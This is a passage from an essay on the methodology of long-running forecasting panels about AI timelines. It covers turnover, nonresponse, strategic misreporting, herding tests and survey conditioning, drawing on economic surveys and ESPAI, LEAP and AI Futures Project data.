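Leaving out the row with no change, each forecaster made ten revisions. In both series, seven of the nine revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were a coin toss, a series would have seven or more matches out of nine about 9% of the time. We can't multiply the two probabilities, because the forecasters saw the same events and influenced each other. Kokotajlo's first move to a later date came from an argument that Lifland had helped develop, and Lifland attributes one of his moves to an earlier date partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

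Coin tosses are the wrong comparison, and even if they were the right one, a 9% result would be weak evidence of slow updating. Rational revisions can go in one direction for a long time, as with the ten-sided die. Median dates also drift later on their own, so a run of later dates is less surprising and a run of earlier dates is more surprising. Both men moved later during 2025, but in the other years nearly every revision moved the dates earlier, so they must have been responding to something, such as evidence, arguments or each other.

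The runs are evidence against noise as the main cause of the changes. Random errors make revisions reverse direction, and each of these series reversed only twice in about five to eight years. The runs are equally evidence against the idea that people in this field can only move their dates closer, since both men also moved theirs later by years and gave reasons.

To go beyond this, a panel needs forecasters to give the probability of one fixed event at regular intervals. The AI Futures Project is close to doing this. Its members aim to update every quarter, and for August they published full distributions for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's 10%, 50% and 90% dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. If they also reported, each quarter, the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035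 under one unchanged definition, two years of updates would yield seven revisions per person for each date. That is too few to show that any one person updates too slowly, but the same design with a few hundred forecasters and a dozen unrelated questions would be a proper test of slow updating.

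## Who answers: attrition, replacement and a changing membership

Any test of whether forecasters update slowly needs answers from the same people for years, but every panel of forecasters loses members and recruits new ones. If the people who join expect AGI sooner than the people who leave, the panel's average forecast will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, documented that averages in the US SPF mix changes in what forecasters expect with changes in who the forecasters are. They therefore warned against studying the series of averages and recommended following individual forecasters instead. According to Clements (2021), in *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, they thought turnover would be harmless if organisers recruited at random from a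 stable population and if members' decisions to answer were unrelated to their forecasts. They knew of no evidence for either assumption.

### How quickly forecasters come and go

The US SPF had lost many of its members by the time the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990, and a batch of new ones joined soon after. Permanent turnover has since been slow. Clements counts an average of 39.3 respondents per quarterly survey from 1991 to 2014. On average, 1.4 of them were answering for the first time and 1.4 for the last time. At that rate, half the members would leave in about five years.

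Skipped waves change the membership much faster. In the European Central Bank's survey, about 52 forecasters answered each quarter between 1999 and early 2014. Oinonen and Paloviita (2014), in *Analysis of aggregated inflation expectations based on the ECB SPF survey*, found that from one quarter to the next, an average of eight forecasters stopped answering and eight others started or resumed. Most of those eight must have been returning after a gap, because only 113 different forecasters took part over the whole period. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) covers 103 forecasters in the same survey between 1999 and 2019. None answered every round, and only 18 never missed more than four in a row.

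Forecasters don't seem to skip survey rounds at random. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, found that the European forecasters who answer most often also make smaller errors, and that membership is often least stable when the outlook is most uncertain. To explain low response rates in uncertain times, Clements cites the idea that forecasts then take more work to produce. An AI panel may have the same problem in the month after a surprising model release, when organisers most want answers but busy researchers would have to rethink their forecasts to give them.

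Clements compared joiners and leavers with regular members of the US panel. In their last survey, leavers' squared errors on current-quarter growth were about 50% larger than other members'. Joiners' probability distributions for inflation were less accurate than regular members', and joiners tended to report more uncertainty. But neither group's forecasts were much higher or lower on average than regular members', and some of the differences in accuracy disappeared once Clements allowed for lasting differences between individuals. So turnover in this panel probably affects measures of accuracy and uncertainty more than it affects the average forecast.

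Following individuals also requires reliable records. The US panel's documentation mentions a suspicion that some forecasters were given earlier members' identification numbers, so Clements leaves out the earliest data. When two people share a number, the switch from one to the other looks like a large revision by one person.

### Splitting a change in the average

If organisers can link answers between two waves, they can calculate how much of a change in the average comes from turnover. Call the people who answered both waves stayers, those who answered only the first leavers, and those who answered only the second joiners. Let S₁ and S₂ be the stayers' average forecasts in the two waves, L₁ the leavers' average in the first, and J₂ the joiners' average in the second. If leavers are a share ℓ of the first wave's respondents, that wave's overall average is

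M₁ = (1 − ℓ)S₁ + ℓL₁ = S₁ + ℓ(L₁ − S₁).

If joiners are a share j of the second wave's respondents, then in the same way

M₂ = S₂ + j(J₂ − S₂).

Subtracting one from the other gives

M₂ − M₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + j(J₂ − S₂) − ℓ(L₁ − S₁).

The first bracket is the stayers' average revision, and the rest is the effect of turnover. The turnover effect is zero if joiners and leavers each resemble the stayers, regardless of how many join or leave.

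Changes in a panel's membership can reverse the direction of its headline result. Suppose a panel of 100 people loses 40 members between two waves and recruits 40 others.

| Group | People | Average date, first wave | Average date, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 60 | 2050 | 2052 |
| Leavers | 40 | 2060 | No answer |
| Joiners | 40 | No answer | 2042 |
| Everyone who answered | 100 in each wave | 2054 | 2048 |

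The headline date moved six years earlier, even though every stayer's forecast moved two years later. The formula gives a change of 2 + 0.4 × (−10) − 0.4 × 10 = −6. A journalist would report that experts now expect AGI sooner.

The formula is exact for averages but not for medians. Since some people answer "never", it is better to apply the formula to the probability of a fixed event, such as HLMI by 2040, than to dates. It also works for ESPAI's averaged curves if the analyst takes one target year at a time. For medians, the organisers can instead report the stayers' median next to everyone's.

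A member who skips one wave counts as a leaver and then as a joiner. Suppose a panel of 40 gives AGI by 2040 an average probability of 30%, and one member who says 90% misses a wave. The average falls by 1.5 points and rises again when the member returns. Reversals like this make the panel appear to overreact to news, so Nordhaus's test should use a fixed group of members.

In practice, turnover has done little to distort the average inflation forecasts in the European survey. For each quarter, Oinonen and Paloviita compared the change in the average forecast of all respondents with the average revision by those who stayed in the panel. The two were very similar, even during the financial crisis and for forecasts four or five years ahead.

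AI panels can't count on this, because their members disagree far more. If eight of 52 members leave and eight others replace them at random, the average typically moves by about 8% of the standard deviation of the members' forecasts. For inflation forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, that is 0.02 points, too little to notice. If members' probabilities for AGI by 2040 have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average will typically move by about two points each wave from turnover alone. This assumes that joiners and leavers hold the same views on average.

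### What missing answers could hide

Restricting the analysis to stayers removes the effect of turnover, but it also discards everyone who missed a wave. Engelberg and colleagues developed a way to keep them by putting limits on what they might have said. As Oinonen and Paloviita apply it, they assume that nobody with a missing answer revised by less than the lowest revision among the stayers, or by more than the highest. Let R be the stayers' average revision, A and B the lowest and highest individual revisions, and m the share of people missing from one of the two waves. The average revision for everyone then lies between

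(1 − m)R + mA and (1 − m)R + mB.

For the fourth quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the limits on the change in the average one-year inflation forecast were −0.88 and −0.24 percentage points. Both are negative, so the average forecast fell whatever the absent members thought, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

Clements points out that the limits may be too narrow if absent members differ systematically from those who answered. For a large AI panel, the limits are more likely to be too wide, because the largest revision among 300 people will often come from someone who misread the question, and that one answer sets the limit for every missing member.

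When some members don't answer, we can still put useful limits on the panel's median, however much those members have revised their forecasts. Suppose 20 of 100 members don't answer. If all 20 would have given later dates than everyone else, the true median is the 50th of the 80 dates received, counting from the earliest, or the 62.5th percentile. If all 20 would have given earlier dates, the true median is the 37.5th percentile. AI Impacts uses this argument about people who dropped out of the 2023 ESPAI before its last question on human extinction. Even if they were the least worried respondents, the median probability would still be 5%.

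The same argument does not work for people who never opened the survey. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 responded. When more than half the answers are missing, the true median could be almost anything, so researchers have to assume that non-respondents resemble respondents, at least after some adjustment.

The usual adjustment is to give more weight to groups that answered less often. This helps if researchers know which group every invited person belongs to, the groups hold different views, and the people who answered in each group resemble those who didn't. In the 2023 ESPAI, people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave their region. Correcting for their low response rate would raise their share to about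 46% and make the headline date less than a year earlier.

Weighting can't correct for people whose views about AI determine whether they answer. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who declined for such reasons. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks that unlikely. Even at 10%, they would be 8% or 9% of the people invited, so leaving them out couldn't move the median beyond about the 45th or 55th percentile of the answers received.

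Some statistical methods instead estimate each missing forecast. The simplest repeats a member's last answer, but this makes the average slow to respond to news, as abandoned predictions do on Metaculus. Johnson and colleagues estimate what an absent forecaster would say now from the other members' forecasts, relying most on members whose errors have tended to match that person's. In a test on 16 regular members of the European panel over nearly 25 years, their method forecast inflation more accurately than a simple average and gave better-calibrated probabilities, especially when many members were coming and going. The method needs a long record of outcomes, so an AI panel can't yet use it for HLMI, but it could use a simpler version. If a member who said 30% last time is absent, and people who gave similar answers have since raised theirs by five points on average, 35% is a better guess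 than 30%.

### The researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

The first study to survey the same AI researchers twice about HLMI gave a different result from a comparison of separate samples. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI in 2016, and 84 (24%) replied (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). After excluding unusable answers, they could match 49 people who had answered the same version of the HLMI question both times. This group's combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

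Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample, drawn from the 2,652 authors who had published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018. Among the 289 who answered the question about machine intelligence, the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the full 2016 sample. (The 2016 date is usually given as 2061, but Zhang and colleagues recalculated it by taking the median of the respondents' curve parameters instead of averaging their curves.) A reader who saw only the separate samples would conclude, as they did, that opinion had been stable for three years, while a reader who saw only the matched group might conclude that researchers had become much more sceptical.

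The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the definition changed only for the new sample. The 49 people in the matched group answered ESPAI's HLMI question, which covers every task, both times. The new sample was asked when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That standard is easier to meet and should produce earlier dates, so with the original definition the new sample might well have given a date later than 2060.

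In 2016, the 49 people who replied in both years gave a date of 2062, four years later than the full sample's 2058. Their 2019 date was 2076, so an analyst who compared it with the full sample's 2016 date would find a shift of 18 years instead of 14. One reason for the initial gap may be that people who took their first degree in Asia tended to give earlier dates, and they made up 14% of those who replied in 2019 and 29% of those who didn't. But when Zhang and colleagues looked at all the background variables together, none significantly predicted who replied.

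The passage of time explains part of the 14-year shift, but at most about half. About 3.4 years went by between the two answers. Over that period, respondents with no new information could have revised their forecasts by between almost zero and nearly seven years, depending on how they saw the yearly chance of HLMI.

Chance could explain the rest. The shift was not statistically significant at the 5% level, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small size of the group. Predicted dates for HLMI range from the next decade to centuries away, so a few people can greatly change a group's result. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 60 years, the average change among 49 people would have a margin of error of about 17 years. An observed shift of 14 years could then reflect a true shift of anywhere from three years earlier to 31 years later. With 500 people, the margin would be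 about five years.

The study shows how little an unchanged headline result reveals about individuals, and how few people can still be compared when organisers wait three years to contact them again. It doesn't show that researchers became more sceptical between 2016 and 2019.

### Rereading the fall from 2060 to 2047

When ESPAI's HLMI date fell by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, the sample changed in several ways.

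| | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 |
| People invited | A random half of the authors | Every author with a findable address |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Respondents who finished | 73% | 95% |
| Usable HLMI and FAOL forecasts, as a share of respondents | 90% | 90% |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |

Adding the four new venues made almost no difference. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the new venues. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by a quarter of a year. The new-venue group made up about 42% of the sample, so by the formula above it moved the headline date by about 0.1 years. The groups' FAOL dates differed by 6.3 years, which could account for less than three years of the 48-year fall in that date.

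A quarter of the 2022 respondents left before the end, but most of them had already given their timelines, so the jump in the completion rate can't explain much of the change in the HLMI date. The 2022 survey produced 461 usable forecasts for HLMI and 202 for FAOL, together equal to 90% of the number of respondents. The 2023 survey produced 1,714 and 774, again 90%. The people who dropped out may have affected the results on later questions.

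Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation. Among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, the trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the most extreme answers) of the time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for changes in the kinds of people who publish or reply.

Comparing venues within 2023 can't detect a change in respondents since 2022. The 2023 NeurIPS and ICML authors might have differed from those surveyed in 2022 while closely resembling the 2023 authors at other venues. Each year's list consists of people who published the year before, so students who had just entered the field replaced researchers who had stopped publishing. After ChatGPT, people with strong views about AI may also have become either more or less willing to answer a survey about its future.

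The available evidence suggests that new authors were not the main cause. In 2023, neither respondents' time in their field nor their citation count had a significant effect on their HLMI forecasts, though each comparison included only about 200 people. If newcomers and veterans hold similar views, replacing one with the other won't change the average much.

A change in the mix of regions is harder to rule out as the cause of the 13-year shift. In the 2016 wave, the gap between people educated in Asia and in North America was 44 years. If it was still that wide in 2022, replacing 30% of the sample could have produced the whole shift, provided people educated in Asia replaced people educated in North America. With the 11-year gap found in 2023, even going from no respondents educated in Asia to only such respondents would not have been enough. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised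 data, so other researchers could check this by weighting the 2022 and 2023 waves to the same mix of regions.

If nobody had changed their mind, the change in who replied would also have had to be very large to produce the shift. A smooth curve through the 2022 wave's 10% and 50% dates puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at about 35%, compared with 50% in the 2023 wave. Suppose there were only two kinds of researcher, one giving HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 and the other a 20% chance. The first kind would have had to grow from a quarter of respondents to half in fourteen months. That is possible, but much less plausible than many researchers having changed their minds after a year like 2023.

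Some people probably answered both waves, and their answers would be better evidence than any of these checks, but there can't be many of them. Suppose half of the 738 respondents from 2022 published again at one of the six venues the next year, and 24% of those replied, as in the 2019 recontact. That would leave about 90 people. Because ESPAI assigns questions and wordings at random, only about 20 would have answered the same HLMI question twice. AI Impacts could roughly quadruple that number at no cost by giving returning respondents the same question and wording as before.

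AI Impacts said in its 2025 FAQ that the results of the 2024 wave were "coming soon". If that wave covered the same six venues, its results will allow the first comparison between two large ESPAI samples recruited in the same way, and will show whether the 2047 date lasted more than a year. The comparison will still be between different groups of people unless AI Impacts also reports results for those who answered both waves.

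### Who has stayed in LEAP

LEAP can link each member's answers across waves, but it also loses members. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. One would expect this pattern if members who found they couldn't spare 44 minutes a month left right away.

The second fall was 1.7% for economists, 3.5% for superforecasters, 3.8% for the public, 4.7% for computer scientists, 5.3% for people in industry and 7.2% for policy experts. With about 60 to 120 experts of each kind, these differences amount to only a few people. But if these rates continued for three years of monthly surveys, more than half of the economists would remain and only about 7% of the policy experts. Because LEAP gives the four kinds of expert equal weight, fewer than ten policy experts would then account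 for a quarter of the expert average.

These figures compare counts of completed surveys, so they could understate turnover if some members skipped the second wave and returned for the third. The repeated question about AI's importance by 2040 gives a better measure. In the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered it again. Since 399 had completed at least one of the first three waves, at least 66% of those who answered the question the first time did so again. If the number of experts had kept falling by 4% a wave after the large early loss, about 60% would have been left by spring 2026.

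LEAP's comparison uses only the people who answered twice, so turnover can't have caused the 0.20-point rise in the experts' average. But the missing third may have changed their forecasts differently. For the whole group's average not to have risen, they would have had to lower their forecasts by about 0.40 points on average, twice as much as the others raised theirs. People who left because they were short of time probably didn't do that. A larger concern would be if many left because they had decided AI was overhyped, so the organisers should ask departing members for a final forecast and their reason for leaving.

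A panel that runs for years also needs new members, partly to replace those who leave and partly because the field changes. An expert panel recruited in 2025 will include nobody who enters AI research in 2027. The organisers can recruit a new group every year from updated versions of the original lists and report its answers separately at first. If the new members' forecasts match existing members' forecasts in the same wave, the panel probably still represents the field. If they differ, the existing members may have become unrepresentative, or a year of monthly forecasting may have changed how they answer.

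## What else moves an answer: reputation, other forecasters and the survey itself

Even if a panel kept every member for years, changes in its forecasts could still be misleading. Members may misreport their beliefs because others will judge them by their forecasts. They may copy forecasts they have seen. Answering the same questions every month may also change their views, or at least their answers.

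### Why a forecaster might misreport

The most accurate forecast is not always the best one for an economic forecaster's career. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) presents two models in which rational forecasters misreport in opposite directions.

The earlier example of a panel forecasting the best score on an AI test can illustrate both models. Everyone starts at 50, and a member whose private evidence points to 80 should forecast 65 if that evidence is as uncertain as the starting estimate.

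In the first model, the member wants to look well informed. Once the score is known, an audience works out what evidence each member had and admires those whose evidence was close to the score. If the audience assumes that everyone is honest, it will infer from a forecast of 65 that this member's evidence pointed to 80. But the member expects a score of about 65, and so expects to look about 15 points wrong. The member would rather appear to have had evidence pointing to 65, so gives the forecast that someone with that evidence would honestly give, which is 57.5.

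In the second model, the closest forecast wins a prize. Most rivals will be near 50, so anyone who wins there shares the prize with many others. A member whose best estimate is 65 can forecast slightly higher and be almost as likely to be right, because a bell curve is nearly flat at its peak. The member would also have fewer rivals to share the prize with. When everyone in a very large panel reasons this way, this member forecasts about 68.5.

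The general result depends on r, the precision of the private evidence divided by the precision of the shared starting point. In the example, r is 1.

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on private evidence | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | r / (1 + r) | 65 |
| To look well informed to a trusting audience | [r / (1 + r)]² | 57.5 |
| To win a contest | [√(r² + 4r) − r] / 2 | 68.5 |

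Shading toward 50 works only if the audience takes forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the audience knows forecasters do this, forecasts are no longer biased but become less informative. For example, members might reveal only whether their evidence was above or below 50. Forecasters in the model also don't know how good they are. Those who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, since better-informed people's forecasts tend to lie further from the shared starting point.

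Forecasters still face pressure to look competent, even though nobody can yet check a forecast of HLMI against the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that an audience can also judge a forecaster against what others are forecasting at the same time. A researcher who privately expects HLMI in 2032 may say 2040 if colleagues would think 2032 naive, and may switch to 2032 once it has become respectable, which a survey would record as a change of belief.

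A contest would create the opposite problem, even in a panel that uses a proper scoring rule. If only the member with the best score wins money, members maximise their chance of finishing first rather than their expected score, and this favours bold answers. Organisers can avoid this by paying each member in proportion to their score.

### Which forecasters stand apart

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who publish different forecasts even though they hold the same beliefs. Employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being right when few others are. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that next year's growth has a 30% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 1%. If only publicity counts, 30 of them will forecast 2% and 10 will forecast 1%. Their expected rewards are then equal, because the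 2% forecast is three times as likely to be right but three times as many people would share the publicity.

In the model, forecasters whose employers most value publicity stray furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this prediction with 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms gave to Blue Chip between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who have to advertise themselves, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which mostly use forecasts for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. Banks, econometric modelling firms and securities firms fell in between.

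Forecasters lost accuracy by departing from the consensus. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period, and none did so in both halves. But the independents may have sincerely believed in unusual models, and Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour indirect. In their model, the average forecast stays roughly unbiased because, when too many forecasters are on the high side, some gain by moving to the low side.

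A forecaster can also gain publicity by becoming known for an extreme view. Journalists who want that view will call, whether or not it ever proves correct. This has been called the Rolodex hypothesis. It seems more relevant to AI timelines than the contest model, since someone who always predicts AGI within three years, or always denies that it is coming, can attract attention long before anyone knows who was right.

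Seniority may matter too. Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) used two decades of year-end forecasts from the magazine *Business Week* and found that forecasters make more radical and less accurate forecasts as they become older and more established. Lamont told The University of Chicago Magazine that what forecasters "get paid for is their reputation". Tom Stark of the Philadelphia Fed ran a similar analysis on the US SPF, and the results contradicted Lamont's. Stark's paper, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), points to a difference in method between the two surveys and proposes a theory of forecasting that would account for both results. Anonymity therefore may not explain the contradiction, even though *Business Week* names its forecasters and the SPF doesn't.

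Forecasters may also bias a forecast to influence what their audience does with it. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) treats this bias in the same framework as reputation and contests. An AI company's employee might favour an early date because it attracts investors, or a late one because it discourages regulation. The evidence from economics is mixed. Laster and colleagues cite a study of exchange rates in which forecasters leaned toward outcomes that would benefit their employers, but found almost no such lean in the Blue Chip growth forecasts. LEAP could look for this bias by comparing the errors of industry employees with those of other experts on questions that resolve within a year or two.

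### A test for herding and exaggeration

Similar forecasts are not evidence that forecasters copy each other. Members who have read the same benchmark results will give similar answers, and if progress surprises everyone, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Honest forecasts also vary less than outcomes, because a sensible forecaster with uncertain evidence stays fairly close to the shared starting point. Ottaviani and Sørensen complain that the popular press often mistakes this for herd behaviour.

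In 2006 Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati published a test that avoids these mistakes by comparing forecasts with outcomes. They devised it for stock analysts, and economists have since applied it to many other forecasters. It has four steps:

1. Take the consensus that forecasters could have known when they answered, such as the previous wave's published average.
2. Among forecasts above that consensus, find the share for which the outcome was below the forecast.
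3. Among forecasts below the consensus, find the share for which the outcome was above the forecast.
4. Average the two shares.

If forecasters report their true medians, the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of each forecast, and the result is about one half. Suppose someone's true median is a score of 70, but the consensus is 50 and they report 60. The outcome will fall below 60 less than half the time, so herding pushes the result below one half. If they exaggerate and report 80, the outcome will fall below their forecast more than half the time, which pushes the result above one half.

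In symbols, if n₊ forecasts are above the consensus and n₋ are below it, and the outcome lies on the consensus side of k₊ and k₋ of them, then

S = ½(k₊/n₊ + k₋/n₋).

For honest forecasters, S has a variance of (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)/16 in large samples. With 60 forecasts above the consensus and 40 below, the standard deviation is about 0.05. If the outcome was below 42 of the 60 and above 24 of the 40, the shares are 70% and 60%, and S is 0.65. Honest forecasters would rarely produce a figure that high.

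Averaging the two shares protects the test against common shocks. In a year when AI progress beats expectations, outcomes might fall below only 30% of the forecasts above the consensus. Taken alone, that share would look like herding. But outcomes would also exceed about 70% of the forecasts below the consensus, which brings the average back to one half. Common shocks still affect the variance formula, because it treats forecasts as independent, so the test needs many questions as well as many people.

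The choice of consensus matters just as much. Suppose an analyst uses the average from the same wave, which the members could not have seen, and that average is 55 while the outcome is 60. The outcome is then higher than every forecast below the average, so that share is 100%, S cannot be less than one half, and honest members would appear to exaggerate.

### What the test finds in economic panels

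*Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists twenty studies of economic forecasters, which disagree about whether forecasters herd, exaggerate their differences or do neither. One of them, Clements's own *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?* (2015), tested forecasts of annual growth and inflation and found exaggeration, except at the shortest horizon, where forecasters seemed to herd.

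The 2018 paper gives a reason to doubt many of these findings. Clements ran several tests on about 150 members of the US SPF, using their forecasts from 1981 to 2013. One test checks whether members who were above the previous consensus tend to lower their next forecast. By this test, about 60% of members herded when forecasting inflation. But in a regression version of the Bernhardt test, about half of them exaggerated, and the same people can hardly have been doing both.

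Noise explains both results, much as it can look like overreaction. A forecast that is accidentally too high looks like exaggeration, and the lower one that probably follows looks like a return to the herd. Clements counts careless answers as noise, along with differences in forecasting models and in beliefs about the long run if those differences don't improve accuracy. Using a test that this kind of noise doesn't affect, he found herding or exaggeration in relatively few members. He concludes that the data don't support herding.

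A panel on AI would probably have the same problem. Suppose members' honest forecasts of a benchmark score typically differ from the earlier consensus by 5 points, their answers contain a random error of 5 points, and outcomes typically miss the honest forecasts by 10. If all of these follow bell curves, S will be about 0.60 even though nobody exaggerates. Researchers could estimate how much of an apparent exaggeration to discount by using the same repeat questions that measure random error for tests of slow updating.

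The Bernhardt test can't be applied to timelines themselves until HLMI arrives. It also doesn't work on probabilities for events that resolve soon, because a forecast of 40% is always above the outcome if the event doesn't happen and below it if it does. The test needs forecasts of near-term quantities, such as LEAP's question about METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, collected in at least two waves, with the first wave's median published before the second wave.

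### Showing some members the group's answer

Organisers can measure the influence of other forecasters without waiting for outcomes by showing a random half of the members the previous wave's median before they answer. Because the split is random, the two halves should change their answers in the same way apart from any effect of seeing the median.

To measure the effect of showing the median, compare how far members move toward it when they see it and when they don't. Suppose members who were 20 points above the median last time come down by 4 points without seeing it, because unusually high answers tend to contain upward errors. If similar members who see it come down by 9, the display caused 5 points of movement, or a quarter of the original gap. With 150 members in each half, and standard deviations of 25 points for previous answers and 12 for revisions, the margin of error would be about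 11% of the gap, so an effect of a quarter would be easy to detect.

This pull would not prove that members care about their reputations, because other people's forecasts contain information that sensible people should use. In the example of the AI test, a member who saw the honest average of 55 could work out that everyone's evidence averaged 60, and should move to about 60. To separate learning from conformity, the organisers could also tell a random half of the panel that they will publish names with the answers. If those members move further towards the median than the others do, the extra movement comes from having an audience.

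People who already disagree strongly may not change their answers much. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave experts and superforecasters about four months in 2022 to change each other's minds. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Teammates shared their forecasts and written arguments, and in the last stage each team also read another team's summary of its reasoning. The two groups barely converged. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

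So showing people a group's forecast need not produce agreement, even with months of argument and prizes for persuasion. But the tournament is weaker evidence about herding within a group, because an AI expert might ignore superforecasters and still adjust to what other AI experts think. It was also unclear which group should defer to the other, since the two later turned out about equally accurate on near-term questions. A panel can examine herding within a group by showing some experts the experts' median and others the superforecasters' median. Both medians are real, so this requires no deception.

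Panel members who see the median can no longer supply independent forecasts, so the organisers should hide it from part of the panel throughout and use that group's forecasts for the main series. Even those members may learn the median from published reports, in which case the experiment would understate the panel's influence on its members.

### Anonymous, named and displayed forecasts

The Livingston survey and the US SPF conceal who made each forecast so that members can say what they believe without fear of embarrassment. Anonymity helps only if members have a private forecast to give that differs from their public one. Keane and Runkle argued that forecasters' survey answers are honest because they give the survey the same forecasts that they sell. But if the forecasts they sell are strategic, their anonymous answers are too. Ottaviani and Sørensen read Stark's results as confirming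 that forecasters face similar incentives in anonymous and named surveys.

Anonymity may help more with AI researchers than with macroeconomic forecasters, because AI researchers rarely sell forecasts. An employee of an AI company who has never stated a date in public can give one to an anonymous panel without upsetting their employer. Anonymity probably helps less with people who have defended a date in print, since they may want to be consistent even when their answers are anonymous. The organisers could ask members whether they have stated a timeline publicly, then compare how often those who have and those who haven't revise their forecasts.

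With named forecasts, readers can see the reasons for each revision and ask about them, as they can with the AI Futures Project's updates. But a named forecaster may delay a revision to avoid appearing fickle, or make a large one to attract attention. A panel can get most of the benefit of named forecasts by publishing individual forecasts and rationales under permanent identification numbers, although in a small field a distinctive rationale can reveal its author.

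On Metaculus, forecasters can see the crowd's answer as they make their own. Suppose a site shows 2040 and, after some news, everyone believes the right date is 2034, but each person submits a date halfway between the displayed one and their own. The crowd's date moves to 2037 after one round of updates and 2035.5 after the next. Each revision is half the previous one, so Nordhaus's test gives a slope of 0.5, as it would if people updated slowly, although everyone's private belief changed at once. Analysts who find momentum on such a site therefore can't tell whether its users are slow to notice news or are deferring to one another.

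### How taking a survey changes the answers

Taking a survey can change people's later answers, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the Survey of Consumer Expectations, the New York Fed's twelve-month rotating panel. About 1,300 people answer each month, including about 150 new ones, so researchers can compare newcomers with people who have answered several times.

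Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations* (2023), estimated how answers change with each additional survey, controlling for the date and for lasting differences between people. They studied people who completed all twelve surveys, so that dropouts could not account for the changes, but other groups gave similar results. The average forecast of inflation over the next year fell by 1.2 percentage points between the first and second surveys. By the twelfth, it was 2.6 points below its starting level, and uncertainty, measured by the width of the middle half of each person's distribution, was 34% lower. Most of the decline came in the first two months.

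The effect was smaller when surveys were further apart or respondents knew more.

| Survey | Respondents | Time between surveys | Change in forecast of one-year inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | Households | One month | 2.2 points lower after six months |
| University of Michigan | Households | Six months | 0.3 points lower in the second survey |
| Survey of Firms' Inflation Expectations | US executives | Three months | 0.20 to 0.33 points lower after six months |

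The design of the question also affects answers. When the New York Fed's respondents divided probabilities among intervals, the average of their distributions fell by only about half a point. Kim and Binder suggest that respondents had already learned something from the intervals in the first survey. The outermost intervals start at 12% inflation and 12% deflation, and almost a third of newcomers gave a single-number forecast outside that range. Respondents could take similar hints from a list of target years in a question about HLMI.

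Kim and Binder favor the explanation that people start to pay attention to inflation after someone asks them about it. Respondents' expectations of their own earnings, which they presumably followed already, changed much less. If this explanation is right, experienced members no longer represent people who have never taken the survey. Alternatively, people may only get better at expressing beliefs that stay the same, in which case experienced members give the more accurate picture of what the population believes.

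The timing of the effect favours learning as the explanation. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic began, newcomers expected 11.5% inflation on average, while people who had answered before expected 2.4%. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, newcomers' expectations responded about 50% more strongly to petrol prices than those of the most experienced members. If members had only become better at expressing their expectations, these differences wouldn't have appeared unless answering errors also depended on economic events.

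These episodes also weaken a common defence of rotation. The survey's designers argued that steady turnover keeps the mix of newcomers and veterans constant, so conditioning affects every month equally and cancels out of month-to-month changes. But it doesn't cancel if veterans respond differently to news. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) argues that analysts should use only each person's first answers. Kim and Binder would keep the panel, because only repeated answers allow researchers to follow individuals. They advise checking whether a result holds for both newer and more experienced members.

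AI experts probably resemble the executives more than the households. They already follow AI, so they won't learn from another survey that models are improving. But many have never had to say how likely HLMI is by 2040, and may work out a consistent view only after answering a few times. Practice alone could narrow their distributions, which a reader might mistake for growing certainty in the field. The risk is greater for the public, who may start reading about AI because they were surveyed about it.

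If all members join a panel at the same time, researchers can't separate the effects of taking repeated surveys from the effects of news. In the sixth month, every member has taken six surveys and seen the same six months of progress. The New York Fed's twelve-month limit on panel membership wouldn't suit AI timelines either, because nobody would stay long enough to show how their beliefs change over several years.

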